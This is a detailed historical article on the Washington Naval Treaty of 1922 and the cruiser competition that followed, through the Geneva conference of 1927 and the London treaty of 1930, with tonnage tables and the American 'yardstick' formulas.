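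The official texts differ on the units of the Japanese list. The British text labels only the French and Italian tonnages as metric, whereas the American text, printed in the 1922 volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, also labels Japan's as metric. The British version is probably right, because the American one has another error in the same lists. It gives three old French battleships 18,900 tons each, which does not match its own French total, while the British figure of 18,890 does. Even if the Japanese figures were metric, the fleet would come to about 296,600 British tons, and its share of the American total would fall only from 57.3 to 56.4 percent.

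France and Italy did not have to scrap any ships at first. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, explained that their fleets did not exceed the agreed ratio. By tonnage, this was wrong for France. Converted to British tons, its ten ships came to about 217,700 tons, more than 40 percent of the American total, while the ceilings allowed it one third. However, the conference had treated the two countries as special cases from the start.

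### Scrapping, the building holiday and replacement

The treaty took effect only when all five powers had deposited their ratifications in Washington, which they did on 17 August 1923, eighteen months after signing. At the deposit, the French representative declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not extend to other classes of ship.

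From that date the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship not on the lists. HM Stationery Office's tables list 28 American ships, 13 of them unfinished, and 16 Japanese ships, six of them unfinished. Britain was to scrap 20 completed ships and cancel four it was building or planning, and Japan was to cancel eight it had not started. Other counts differ by a few ships, depending on whether they include planned ships and those due for disposal later. Salmond gives 30 American ships of 845,740 tons, the figure in Hughes's opening speech.

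Scrapping had two stages:

1. Within six months of the treaty's taking effect, by February 1924, a navy had to make each ship unfit for war. It had to take out the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the instruments for aiming, the ammunition, the torpedoes and the wireless. It also had to remove either the conning tower (the armoured post from which officers commanded the ship in battle) and all the side armour, or the engines.
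2. Within eighteen months, by February 1925, it had to finish the job by sinking the ship or breaking her up, which meant destroying or removing her machinery, armour and plating. Each power could instead keep one disarmed ship at a time as a target.

The first stage quickly took the ship out of combat service, but it was partly reversible because a navy could remove the guns and store them. The second stage destroyed the hull and armour, which would take years to replace. The American battleship *Washington*, for example, a sister of *Maryland*, was launched in September 1921 and was still incomplete when the treaty was signed. The navy struck her from its list two days later and sank her as a target in November 1924, about three months before the deadline. Each of the three navies could also keep two old ships for non-combatant use once it had disarmed them.

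For ten years from 12 November 1921, the date of Hughes's speech, the building holiday barred every power from laying down capital ships. The exceptions were the two British ships and some tonnage that France and Italy could start in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Naval Gazing reports that neither France nor Italy used this right during the holiday.

After the holiday, a power could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and lay down the new ship after seventeen, which allowed three years for building. Between 1931 and 1939, the United States and Britain could each lay down fifteen ships, at one or two a year, and Japan could lay down nine, at one a year. When a new ship entered service, the navy had to begin disarming the ship it replaced and finish scrapping it within eighteen months. If the new ship was late, the navy still had to begin disarming the old one within four years of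 laying the new keel, so it could not keep the old ship indefinitely by delaying the new one.

Under this schedule the fleets would not match the 5:5:3 ratio exactly until 1942, when they would reach fifteen, fifteen and nine ships. But the treaty could end in 1936, when the United States and Britain would each have only five of their fifteen replacements in service. In the years the treaty was certain to last, the lists of named ships and the building holiday restrained the navies more than the ceilings did.

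Naval Gazing says that the ten-year holiday also did terrible damage to the private British firms that built battleships. Admiral David Beatty, who was in Washington with the British delegation, had wanted slow, continuous construction instead. The schedule suggests why, since after almost ten years without battleship orders, the yards would have had to start fifteen in nine years with whatever skilled workers and equipment they had left.

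Meanwhile, a navy could alter its old ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines. It could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship as thicker decks or bulges, which are extra compartments along the hull that absorb torpedo explosions. It could not change the side armour or the number, calibre or general type of mounting of the main guns, although France and Italy had more freedom. For the eighteen American ships, the allowance came to as much as 54,000 tons that did not count toward the cap, more than the weight of one and a half new battleships. The thicker decks also protected the ships against other battleships, whose shells fall steeply at long range. The United States and Britain also disagreed over whether navies could raise the guns to a higher angle to fire farther. The United States at first read the treaty as forbidding this, but later adopted the British reading that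 it was allowed.

### Turning battlecruisers into carriers

Each power could convert two of the capital ships it was due to scrap into its two large carriers. The stated reason was economy, as the governments had already paid for much of the work. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*. The cap on capital ships therefore led the powers to use large hulls for carriers, although carriers had their own tonnage ceiling. Two carriers of the full 33,000 tons each would have taken up 66,000 of Japan's 81,000 tons, leaving only 15,000 for any others above 10,000 tons.

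The American designers could not turn the hulls of *Lexington* and *Saratoga* into effective carriers within 33,000 tons. According to Naval Gazing, the United States claimed the extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack, and for most of the ships' careers it listed them at 33,000 tons, with a note, though they displaced 36,000. This reading of the clause was strained, because the clause allowed navies to add protection to "existing tonnage", and these were unfinished ships that the navy was redesigning.

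### Private shipyards and foreign buyers

The treaty's size limit applied to private shipyards as well as navies. No capital ship above 35,000 tons could be "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any of the five powers. A British firm therefore could not build a 40,000-ton battleship for Chile, even if the British government had no part in the contract. A limit only on what navies owned would have allowed this.

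Articles XV to XVIII dealt with sales and transfers in more detail:

- Under Article XV, warships that yards in the five countries built for an outside state had to keep within the treaty's limits for a single ship, and a carrier for export could not exceed 27,000 tons.
- Article XVI required the host government to tell the other four promptly when a yard signed such a contract and laid the keel.
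- Article XVII barred a power at war from taking over a warship that its yards were building for another country, or had finished but not delivered.
- Under Article XVIII, no power could give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship in a way that would let her join a foreign navy.

Article XVII barred a power at war from taking over warships it was building for other countries. Britain had done this in August 1914 with two battleships built for the Ottoman Empire, which it renamed *Agincourt* and *Erin*. Both were on the British scrap list of 1922. Without the rule, a country with a large shipbuilding industry could have kept a reserve fleet under construction for foreign customers and seized it when war began. Article XVIII stopped a power from selling its surplus battleships to a friendly state instead of scrapping them.

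These clauses limited the size of export ships but not their number. They could not bind states outside the treaty, but such a state would have had to build any battleship over the size limit itself or order it from a yard outside the five countries. In 1922 that was a serious obstacle. Naval Gazing points out that the five parties included every major naval power, since the peace treaty had disarmed Germany and Russia was in chaos.

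### Changing, suspending and ending the treaty

The delegates knew that fifteen years was a long time in naval technology. Salmond criticised the treaty for restricting the development of battleships but not of aircraft, potentially the most dangerous threat to them. Article XXI required the United States to call a conference on technical and scientific developments as soon as possible after August 1931, when the treaty would have been in force for eight years. Any power could also ask for a conference earlier if it thought changed circumstances had materially affected its security at sea. In both cases the powers could amend the treaty only by agreement. If an outside state began a large building programme, a party that felt threatened could ask for talks, but it had no right to exceed its own limits.

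Under Article XXII, a power fighting a war that it thought affected its naval security could give notice and suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. The other powers would then consult, and if they could not agree on temporary changes, any of them could suspend its obligations too. Salmond thought the article presumably covered wars between the parties as well as wars with outsiders. Even during a suspension, two rules blocked the quickest ways of gaining battleships at the start of a war. A power could not turn a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except as a permitted carrier, and it could not seize ships built for foreign customers.

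The treaty was to last at least until 31 December 1936. It would end on that date if a power gave notice by the end of 1934; otherwise it would continue until two years after a power gave notice. The text set no earliest date for giving notice, although Salmond wrote that no power could do so before 31 December 1934. All five powers had to meet in conference within a year of any notice.

Any of the five powers, including the two with the smallest fleets, could end the treaty for all of them by giving notice. This made sense because the limits were set in proportion to one another, and no power would have accepted its ceiling while a rival built freely. A power that followed the rules could not lay down its first extra battleship until two years after giving notice, and would then need about three years to finish it, going by the treaty's own allowance for building. The others would have about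 five years to prepare. But leaving would also free the United States to build, and it could outbuild any of the other powers.

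## Competition in cruisers and other uncapped ships, 1922–1929

The treaty stopped most battleship building, but a navy could still order as many cruisers as its legislature would fund, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Within five years all five powers were building "treaty cruisers" designed to reach those limits. Critics have said ever since that the treaty only moved the arms race from one type of ship to another. The size of the new cruisers supports this criticism more than the spending figures do.

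### How the maximum became the standard size

Naval Gazing traces the treaty's cruiser limits to Britain's wartime *Hawkins* class, which displaced about 9,800 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. The limits also suited the U.S. Navy. According to GlobalSecurity's reference page *Treaty Cruiser*, it had already spent two years designing cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for Pacific distances.

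Once rivals could build cruisers up to the treaty's limits on size and guns, a navy that ordered a smaller cruiser had to expect it to meet a larger one. The smaller ship would probably lose, because its 6-inch shells weighed only about 100 pounds, while the larger ship's 8-inch shells weighed about 250. The treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, so cost was a navy's only reason to build below the maximum.

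The last light cruisers Britain finished before the war displaced about 5,400 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Navies had also built armoured cruisers well above 10,000 tons, but the battlecruiser had made them obsolete. Britain's 48 completed cruisers averaged just under 5,000 tons in February 1927, according to figures in Szudarek (2014), *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*. A cruiser built to the treaty's 10,000-ton limit was therefore about twice as large as the average British cruiser.

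A 10,000-ton cruiser was also expensive. In 1927 it cost £2,140,000, plus £215,000 a year to keep in full commission, according to Hansard's *Naval Armaments Conference*. The latest battleship cost about £7 million (Hansard, 1925), so a navy could buy three treaty cruisers for the price of one battleship. Both types cost a little over £200 a ton. At that rate, a cruiser of the pre-war size would have cost about £1.15 million in 1927.

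Britain eventually built cruisers slightly below the maximum tonnage to save money. The Admiralty put the cost of its full-sized cruisers at £2,180,000 each and that of a smaller, 8,400-ton type at £1,800,000, or 17 percent less (Hansard, 1929). The smaller ships still had 8-inch guns, but fewer of them.

### Numbers and tonnage by country

Japan laid down the first two of the new 8-inch cruisers in 1922, rating them at only 7,100 tons each. Britain started its first treaty cruisers in 1924. By 1927 it had laid down thirteen of 10,000 tons and one of 8,300 tons, according to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982). The table includes every new cruiser with guns of about 8 inches, at the tonnage its navy declared.

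| 8-inch cruisers | Building, authorised or projected in 1926 (Hall) | Laid down 1922–29 | Declared tonnage of those laid down |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 13 | 15 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 10 | 12 | 108,400 |
| United States | 8 | 8 | 80,000 |
| France | not given | 6 | 60,000 |
| Italy | not given | 4 | 40,000 |

In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more, which brought the American programme to 23 ships and 230,000 tons.

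Hall describes all the ships in his 1926 count as 10,000-ton cruisers, but some of the Japanese ones were smaller. Szudarek's table lists six Japanese cruisers then under construction, totaling 54,200 tons, which fits four ships of 10,000 tons and two of 7,100. Time magazine also credited Japan with only four large new cruisers, against fourteen for Britain, three for France and two for Italy.

The United States started late and from a weak position. According to Hall, it had built no cruisers during the war because its yards were busy with destroyers and merchant ships. Congress authorised eight large cruisers in 1924, but President Calvin Coolidge omitted money for the last three from his 1927 budget, and Congress restored it.

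According to Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer and history instructor at the U.S. Naval Academy, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction by 1927, and the United States had 155,000. If the battleship ratio had applied to cruisers, Japan would have had 93,000 tons to the United States' 155,000, less than half its actual total.

### Destroyers and submarines

The treaty set no total for destroyers and submarines either. In the mid-1920s William Bridgeman, First Lord of the Admiralty, complained that Britain had laid down only eleven of the 329 warships the five powers had started since the war. Japan built many of the others, and by 1927 it had 72 destroyers of post-war design, according to Hoffman. Britain ordered 22 naval vessels between December 1924 and November 1927, but only six were submarines and only one was a destroyer (Hansard, 1927).

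The Americans still had a large stock of wartime destroyers, more than half of them obsolete according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927). Their new submarines were few but much larger than the older ones. The six V-type boats, three of them built by 1927, displaced 2,100 tons and carried 5-inch guns, while the S type displaced 800 to 900 tons and had 4-inch guns.

Japan could use the smaller ships to compensate for its lower battleship ratio. Japanese planners intended submarines, destroyers and cruisers to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before the battleships met.

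### Carriers above and below the threshold

The treaty did cap carriers, but far above what any navy owned. In 1922 the United States had only the 12,000-ton *Langley*, and Japan had the 7,500-ton *Hōshō*. *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, battlecruisers converted to carriers, together added more than five times *Langley*'s tonnage. Hoffman holds that these two ships existed only because of the treaty.

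Later events suggest that the half-built hulls mattered as much as the cap. The U.S. Navy kept asking for carriers to fill its allowance, but its General Board ranked them last among its priorities and ranked modernising old battleships first. Congress authorised only one more carrier between 1923 and 1932. From 1934, as the limits neared their end, the navy always asked for more battleships than carriers. Its admirals seem to have accepted carriers as a good use for hulls they would otherwise have scrapped, without yet preferring them to battleships.

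Japan went further and designed a carrier that would not count toward its limit. It declared *Akagi* and *Kaga*, its own two conversions, at 26,900 tons each, which left 27,200 tons of its allowance. But the treaty did not count a ship of 10,000 tons or less as a carrier. At the Geneva naval conference of 1927, the U.S. Naval Institute reported, Japan proposed that any new agreement also exempt carriers under 10,000 tons. In November 1929 Japan laid down *Ryūjō*, designed at about 8,000 tons.

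*Ryūjō* would have given Japan a third fleet carrier without using any of its treaty tonnage. A country that built several such ships could have added a good deal of air power, although small carriers hold fewer aircraft and handle them less easily in bad weather. The exemption for small carriers ended before Japan could repeat the design, because the London treaty of 1930, agreed while *Ryūjō* was still under construction, counted carriers of every size. Since the ship would now count toward Japan's limit either way, Japan gave her a second hangar.

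### Old battleships made better

A navy that could not replace its battleships could still improve them. It could add the protection that the treaty allowed and modify the guns to raise to a higher angle, which used no tonnage. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, thirteen American battleships could raise their guns only to 15 degrees and fire about 22,000 yards, while British battleships could raise theirs to 20 degrees and fire about 24,000 yards.

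In a long-range duel, the Americans would have been under fire for the first 2,000 yards of their approach before they could return fire. At a closing speed of 20 knots, that would have lasted only three minutes, but a slower fleet might never have closed the gap if the enemy kept its distance. According to Hoffman, the Americans modernised their ships so thoroughly that Britain protested. The treaty had fixed the number of old battleships, but a navy with money could still make each one more effective.

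### Did the caps cause the shift?

The strongest evidence that the treaty's limits affected cruiser building is the ships' design. Without a common limit, five countries with different coasts, trade routes and enemies would probably not all have settled on 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and cruisers might have become larger. However, the Americans had chosen that size before the treaty, so the limit confirmed an existing trend as well as spreading it.

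Britain also shifted its spending toward cruisers. The 22 vessels it ordered in the three years to November 1927 cost about £20 million, and about three quarters of that went to seven cruisers, at a little over £2 million each. In 1921 the Admiralty had hoped to spend the money on battleships. Hall argues that, because the treaty limited capital ships and carriers, Americans who wanted to challenge British control of the seas had to do so with smaller ships, above all cruisers.

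But the navies had reasons to build cruisers anyway. The United States clearly had too few, and Britain had worn out many of its own in the war and had long trade routes to patrol. Hoffman blames the competition on the powers' failure to limit smaller ships, not on the limits they did accept. He is partly right, since a treaty covering every class would have left little room for a cruiser race. But this does not show that capping only battleships was harmless, because a navy that cannot build the battleships it wants has more money and more reason to build cruisers.

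Total naval spending fell in all three of the largest navies, so the powers did not simply move their money from battleships to cruisers. The treaty caused only part of the fall. British naval spending dropped from £334 million in 1918–19 to estimates of £84 million in 1920–21, before the conference met. From 1923 to 1929 the estimates stayed between about £55 million and £61 million. The treaty made it easier for the Treasury to get a figure it already wanted. Hall records that in 1919 a Cabinet committee had tried to hold the navy to £60 million, and had said that this limit must stand even if no naval agreement proved possible.

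American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934, according to Hoffman. But 1918 was a war year, so the treaty can explain at most part of that fall. The Japanese navy's share of the national budget also seems to have fallen by about half.

### What the powers might have built instead

Without the caps, the three governments would probably have built fewer battleships than their admirals had planned but more than the treaty allowed. The highest official figures came from the U.S. Navy's General Board. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the board proposed in 1921 to limit the United States and Britain to 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 600,000. These limits were almost twice the treaty's.

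Hoffman doubts that the western navies would have been any larger without treaties. Congress had rejected President Wilson's 1919 expansion plan, slowed the 1916 programme and cut the number of sailors below what the existing fleet needed. He also estimates that without an agreement Japan would have had 55 percent of American capital-ship strength, close to what the treaty allowed it.

His argument works better for the United States than for Japan or Britain. Japan's Diet had already voted for the whole eight-eight fleet, though the country may have lacked the money to finish it. The British Admiralty wanted eight new capital ships in two years for £84 million, as much as the whole navy's estimates for 1920–21, and the government had ordered four by the time the conference opened. Once Japan or Britain had started building in earnest, Congress might well have changed its mind.

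The cruiser race was much smaller than these plans. The United States, Britain and Japan laid down 335,200 tons of 8-inch cruisers in eight years. This was 31 percent of the 1,079,100 tons of new capital ships they were to give up under Hughes's opening plan, or 45 percent including the fifteen more cruisers that Congress authorised in 1929. Time estimated that the United States would need to spend at least $140 million to bring its large cruisers into a 5:5:3 ratio with those of Britain and Japan. The United States had already spent more than twice as much on the unfinished capital ships of 1921.

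Cruisers also provided less fighting power for the money. A British treaty cruiser's eight guns fired about 2,000 pounds of shell in one salvo, roughly the weight of a single shell from a 16-inch gun. The new battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* each had nine 16-inch guns. For the price of one of these battleships, Britain could have three cruisers, which together fired a third of the weight of shell and had armour a battleship could easily pierce. Cruisers could scout, hunt merchant ships and protect them, but they could not take a battleship's place in the line of battle.

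Even so, this smaller competition caused a serious quarrel between Britain and the United States. The Washington treaty had settled their rivalry in battleships, the class in which they could most easily accept equality. Agreeing on cruisers was harder because the two countries wanted them for different purposes.

### The Geneva conference of 1927

In February 1927 Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined. The French argued that naval limits could not be separated from limits on armies and air forces, which the League of Nations was then discussing. They also wanted a single limit on each navy's total tonnage, which the navy could divide among ship types as it chose. And they feared having to accept equality with Italy in smaller ships, as they had in battleships. Italy was interested only if the conference accepted that equality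 from the start. France and Italy sent observers, and the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva on 20 June.

The three governments had done little to prepare. The U.S. State Department thought preliminary talks unnecessary, and the British intended to surprise the Americans with their proposals, as Hughes had surprised everyone in 1921. According to Szudarek, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, forbade a British delegate, Lord Cecil, to tell his American colleagues what was in the plan.

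The Americans proposed limiting the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in a 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan. For cruisers, they suggested 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for the first two and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British Naval Staff had counted ships instead, allowing five cruisers to work with the fleet for every three battleships and adding cruisers for trade routes in rough proportion to each country's shipping.

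| Cruisers needed, by the British Naval Staff's calculation | With the fleet | On trade routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| United States | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Japan | 15 | 6 | 21 |

Britain had about 80,000 miles of trade routes. The Admiralty assumed that twelve of the 45 cruisers would be refitting or refuelling at any time, which left 33, or about one for every 2,500 miles. It called this need absolute, meaning that it would not shrink if other navies became smaller.

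The British wanted only 15 of their 70 cruisers to be of the largest type. The other 55 would be smaller, and new cruisers outside the quota for large ones would be limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The whole force would displace about 600,000 tons, twice the highest American figure. At 300,000 tons, Britain could have had 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons, or 70 averaging about 4,300 tons, smaller than the ships it already owned.

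American admirals wanted fewer and larger ships because they had few overseas bases. They were also suspicious of the British proposal on guns. The U.S. Naval Institute explained that Britain had more than forty fast merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones, so these ships would be more valuable in war if cruisers carried only 6-inch guns. On 5 July Admiral Hilary Jones, one of the American delegates, said that he would not discuss a cruiser total above 400,000 tons and that the United States must be free to have 25 of the largest type. Those 25 would take up 250,000 tons, leaving enough for twenty ships of 7,500 tons. The figure of 25 surprised Secretary of State Frank Kellogg because the navy planned to have eighteen.

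Each side had a reasonable case against the other. Hall notes that submarines, which destroyers had to fight, brought Britain close to starvation in the First World War, not surface raiders. Britain had also just laid down fourteen 8-inch cruisers while telling others that smaller ones would do. The British replied that if a treaty capped only total tonnage, every new cruiser would be of the largest size, and the previous five years supported this prediction.

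Equality was the deeper difficulty. Britain publicly told the Americans that they could build as many cruisers as it did, but ministers disliked the idea because British cruisers would be spread around the world, while the American navy could concentrate an equal number at one point. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wrote that parity would give the United States "supremacy". The Cabinet also heard that if the Americans built seventy cruisers, Japan would demand fifty and Britain would then need more than seventy, so Britain's "absolute" need would have risen with the size of a rival's navy.

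In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise they thought the Americans might accept. It set a combined limit of 500,000 tons for Britain's cruisers and destroyers, with another 25 percent for ships past their retirement age, and allowed Britain twelve 8-inch cruisers and Japan eight. The British naval experts at Geneva approved it. But Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, told ministers in London that it left Britain too few small cruisers and destroyers, and he opposed American equality in every class. The Cabinet recalled its delegates and sent them back to insist on separate limits for large and small cruisers. It also declared that any temporary agreement on equality must not become a permanent principle.

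By then the dispute had mainly shifted from total tonnage to how a navy might use it. Time reported that the British and Americans had agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers as a basis for limitation. According to the Admiralty's account in Hansard (1927), the Americans insisted on building as many ships of the largest size as they liked within the total. Britain could accept equal tonnage only if most of the American ships were too small to outmatch its own.

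The absence of France and Italy made a settlement harder to reach and less useful. Britain had hoped to save money by making future battleships smaller and keeping old ones longer. Bridgeman estimated that the savings on battleships and cruisers together would exceed £5 million a year in the 1930s. But the Americans could answer that three powers had no right to rewrite a treaty among five. Any agreement on cruisers would also have needed an escape clause for Britain in case France or Italy started a large building programme.

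The conference broke up on 4 August without an agreement. Each delegation had also faced a hostile press, and William Shearer, a lobbyist for American shipbuilders, had worked in Geneva against a settlement. Cecil resigned from the government in protest. In the United States the failure strengthened the members of Congress who wanted a larger navy, and Congress authorised the fifteen cruisers in 1929 as a result. The act also allowed the president to suspend their construction if the powers reached a new agreement on naval limits.

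## The London treaty of 1930 and the caps on every class

The five powers met again in London on 21 January 1930 and signed a treaty on 22 April. In it the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well as on battleships and carriers. Their navies wanted much the same things as they had at Geneva in 1927, but the governments in Washington and London had changed.

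### New governments and civilian negotiators

Herbert Hoover, who became president in March 1929, thought large armies and navies wasteful. In Britain, Ramsay MacDonald's Labour Party won an election that spring after promising to save money by limiting navies. MacDonald soon accepted equality with the United States in cruisers, which the previous Cabinet had refused to make permanent.

Hoover and MacDonald both tried to keep admirals out of the bargaining. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989) recounts that Hoover wanted a "conference before a conference", in which politicians would settle the main points in advance. His ambassador in London, Charles Dawes, announced that statesmen would handle the talks. But the politicians still needed the navy's figures, and Secretary of State Henry Stimson warned MacDonald that the Senate might reject a treaty the General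 Board opposed.

MacDonald also reduced Britain's demands. In 1927 the Admiralty had called 70 cruisers an absolute need. MacDonald first asked for 60, then accepted 50 in August 1929, although Britain's trade routes were as long as before. The Admiralty officially attributed the reduction to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy.

The Depression explains less of this than one might expect, because Britain and the United States had agreed on most points before the Wall Street crash of October 1929. It made a building race harder to afford, but according to *Peace and Disarmament*, a comparative history of the naval talks, more and more countries lost interest in disarmament as the Depression deepened after the conference.

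### The search for a yardstick

At Geneva, Britain had wanted many small cruisers and the United States fewer large ones. Hoover hoped to resolve this disagreement with a formula that converted both kinds into a common unit. On 22 April 1929 his representative Hugh Gibson suggested to a League of Nations commission that the powers compare ships by age, displacement and gun calibre. The next day Hoover told reporters that tonnage did not represent "the fighting strength of ships", according to the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1929). Newspapers called the formula the "yardstick".

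Admiral Hilary Jones supplied one version in June:

E = D × A × G

E is the ship's fighting value, D is its displacement, A is a factor for its age and G is a factor for its guns. The age factor was 1.00 for a new ship and fell by 0.02 a year, so a 20-year-old ship had 60 percent of its original fighting value. Jones set the gun factor at 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns.

The General Board thought any such formula unsound, but if the government had to have one, the Board preferred E = D × A, which left out the guns. Its age factor A was 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K, where n is the ship's age in years and K is taken from a table. A ship keeps her full value until she is two, then loses it faster and faster. The Board thought a cruiser was worth half her original value at twenty, so K for a cruiser is 972. The table applies both formulas to a 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns.

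| Age of the ship | Value by Jones's formula | Value by the Board's formula |
|---|---|---|
| New | 6,720 | 7,000 |
| 10 years | 5,376 | about 6,020 |
| 20 years | 4,032 | 3,500 |

The choice of age factor mattered because most British cruisers were already in service, while most of the American ones had not yet been built. The less an old ship counted, the more tonnage Britain could keep under an agreement on equal strength.

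A gun's value depended on the range at which one expected to fight. By Price's figures, a 6-inch gun fired nine shots a minute and an 8-inch gun three. With shells of about 100 and 250 pounds, the smaller gun delivered 900 pounds a minute and the larger one 750. Jones considered the 6-inch gun just as effective at normal battle ranges, but Admiral J. M. Reeves of the General Board argued that the 8-inch gun's range was "overwhelmingly superior". A ship that could hit from farther away might win before her opponent got close enough to benefit from firing faster.

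The formula also left out speed and armour. Stimson's telegram of late July, in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, treated them as depending on the other factors. The General Board's deeper objection was that a ship's value depended on its task. A small cruiser might be excellent for guarding merchant ships near a British base but of little use in the middle of the Pacific.

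Dawes did not expect naval experts from different countries to agree on a formula, or "yardstick", if they met to write one, according to a newspaper report, *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"*. Stimson planned for each government to draw up its own formula and for the politicians to then compare them. MacDonald wrote that they could do little without the yardstick, as a State Department telegram records. But the Americans applied their formulas without telling the British the values they used, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. So Britain could not check whether an American claim to equality followed from the formula.

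### Three cruisers in dispute

By September 1929 MacDonald was offering to limit Britain to 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, 15 of them heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns). On 11 September Hoover called the General Board to the White House and had its secretary work out an equivalent American fleet, which came to 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing light cruisers of the *Omaha* class, and five new light cruisers. Including the gun factor reduced the number of new ships from five to four and a half.

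Hoover took this as the Board's agreement that the two fleets were equal. The Board replied that it had only confirmed the arithmetic. After more visits from officials that evening, it accepted the fleet with five new light cruisers but still insisted on 21 heavy ones.

MacDonald would allow the United States only 18 heavy cruisers, because Japan would demand ships in proportion. Congress had approved 23, and he feared that this number would give Japan 16, one more than Britain. If the Americans had 18, Japan could claim 13 and might settle for 12. Price attributes these figures to the 5:5:3 ratio, but they are close to 70 percent of the American numbers, the share Japan wanted.

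The two sides were still three ships, or 30,000 tons, apart in November. The Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929) reports that Dawes called this a minor matter in a total of 2,400,000 tons. Hoover closed the gap by changing his advisers. Admiral William Pratt, the senior naval adviser in London, thought war with Britain impossible and saw merit in 6-inch guns. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, one of the officers Pratt had chosen, called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" that sacrificed protection for speed and heavy guns. In February the American delegation accepted a limit of 18 such cruisers.

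The treaty set an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers, though it contained no yardstick. For each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers, the United States could instead build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. This rate valued a ton of light cruiser at about 0.66 of a ton of heavy cruiser, far below Jones's 0.96. The negotiators probably derived the rate from the gap between the American and British cruiser totals. If the United States stopped at 15 heavy cruisers, its total would be 45,500 tons short of Britain's 339,000, and a third of 45,500 is 15,167. The full exchange therefore gave the United States the same cruiser tonnage as Britain, regardless of the ships' value in battle.

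### The tonnage table

The treaty divided cruisers by gun calibre alone, classing those with guns above 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light. Destroyers could displace up to 1,850 tons and carry guns up to 5.1 inches. The ceilings applied to the completed ships each navy had on 31 December 1936, when the treaty would end.

| Ceiling in tons | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
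|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The treaty capped British and Japanese heavy cruisers at the declared tonnage of the ships each country had laid down since 1922, so neither could start another. The United States had laid down ten, totaling about 100,000 tons, by the day of signing and could add 80,000 tons more. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, perhaps the main benefit for the American navy was that Japan had to halt or sharply reduce its building while the United States caught up.

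The treaty limited total tonnage for light cruisers and for destroyers, but not the number of ships. A power could move tonnage between the two classes, up to 10 percent of the ceiling of the class that received it.

### How Japan came close to 70 percent

Japan's delegates had come demanding a heavy cruiser force 70 percent as large as America's, the same ratio for the smaller classes overall, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The Americans first offered 60 percent. By the end of February they were reportedly willing to concede 65 percent in light cruisers, but not 70 percent in heavy ones, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Arguments* (1930).

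Senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, reached a compromise in private talks on 13 March. Japan would accept about 60 percent in heavy cruisers in return for 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. Japan's total fell 1,290 tons short of the full 70 percent, less than the weight of one destroyer.

That percentage includes submarines, and without them Japan's share falls to 66 percent. Japan's plan to wear down the American fleet depended more on the number of submarines it had than on the ratio. Japan received equality in submarines because the Americans lowered their own ceiling, and its allowance was 25,300 tons less than it had asked for.

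A timetable softened the terms on heavy cruisers. The United States expected to complete 15 by 1935, but it agreed not to complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Japan's tonnage would stay fixed while the American total rose:

| Year | Most American heavy cruisers in service | Their tonnage | Japan's share of the tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 72% |
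| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 68% |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 64% |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 60% |

The powers were due to meet again in 1935, and the treaty left each free to take any position then. Japan could therefore formally accept 60 percent, keep more than 70 percent until the next conference, and reopen the question before its share fell. Its delegates made this argument to Tokyo on 14 March, adding that the Americans had practically recognised 70 percent overall while avoiding the appearance of surrender.

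The British read that telegram five days later. According to Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, Britain's codebreakers deciphered 397 messages sent by the visiting delegations and their governments, and had broken the Japanese codes almost completely. But some messages took weeks to decipher. In February the naval ministry in Tokyo had sent its delegation a telegram advising it to make agreement look unlikely if Britain and the United States would not change their positions. The codebreakers finished deciphering it on 14 March, a day after the compromise.

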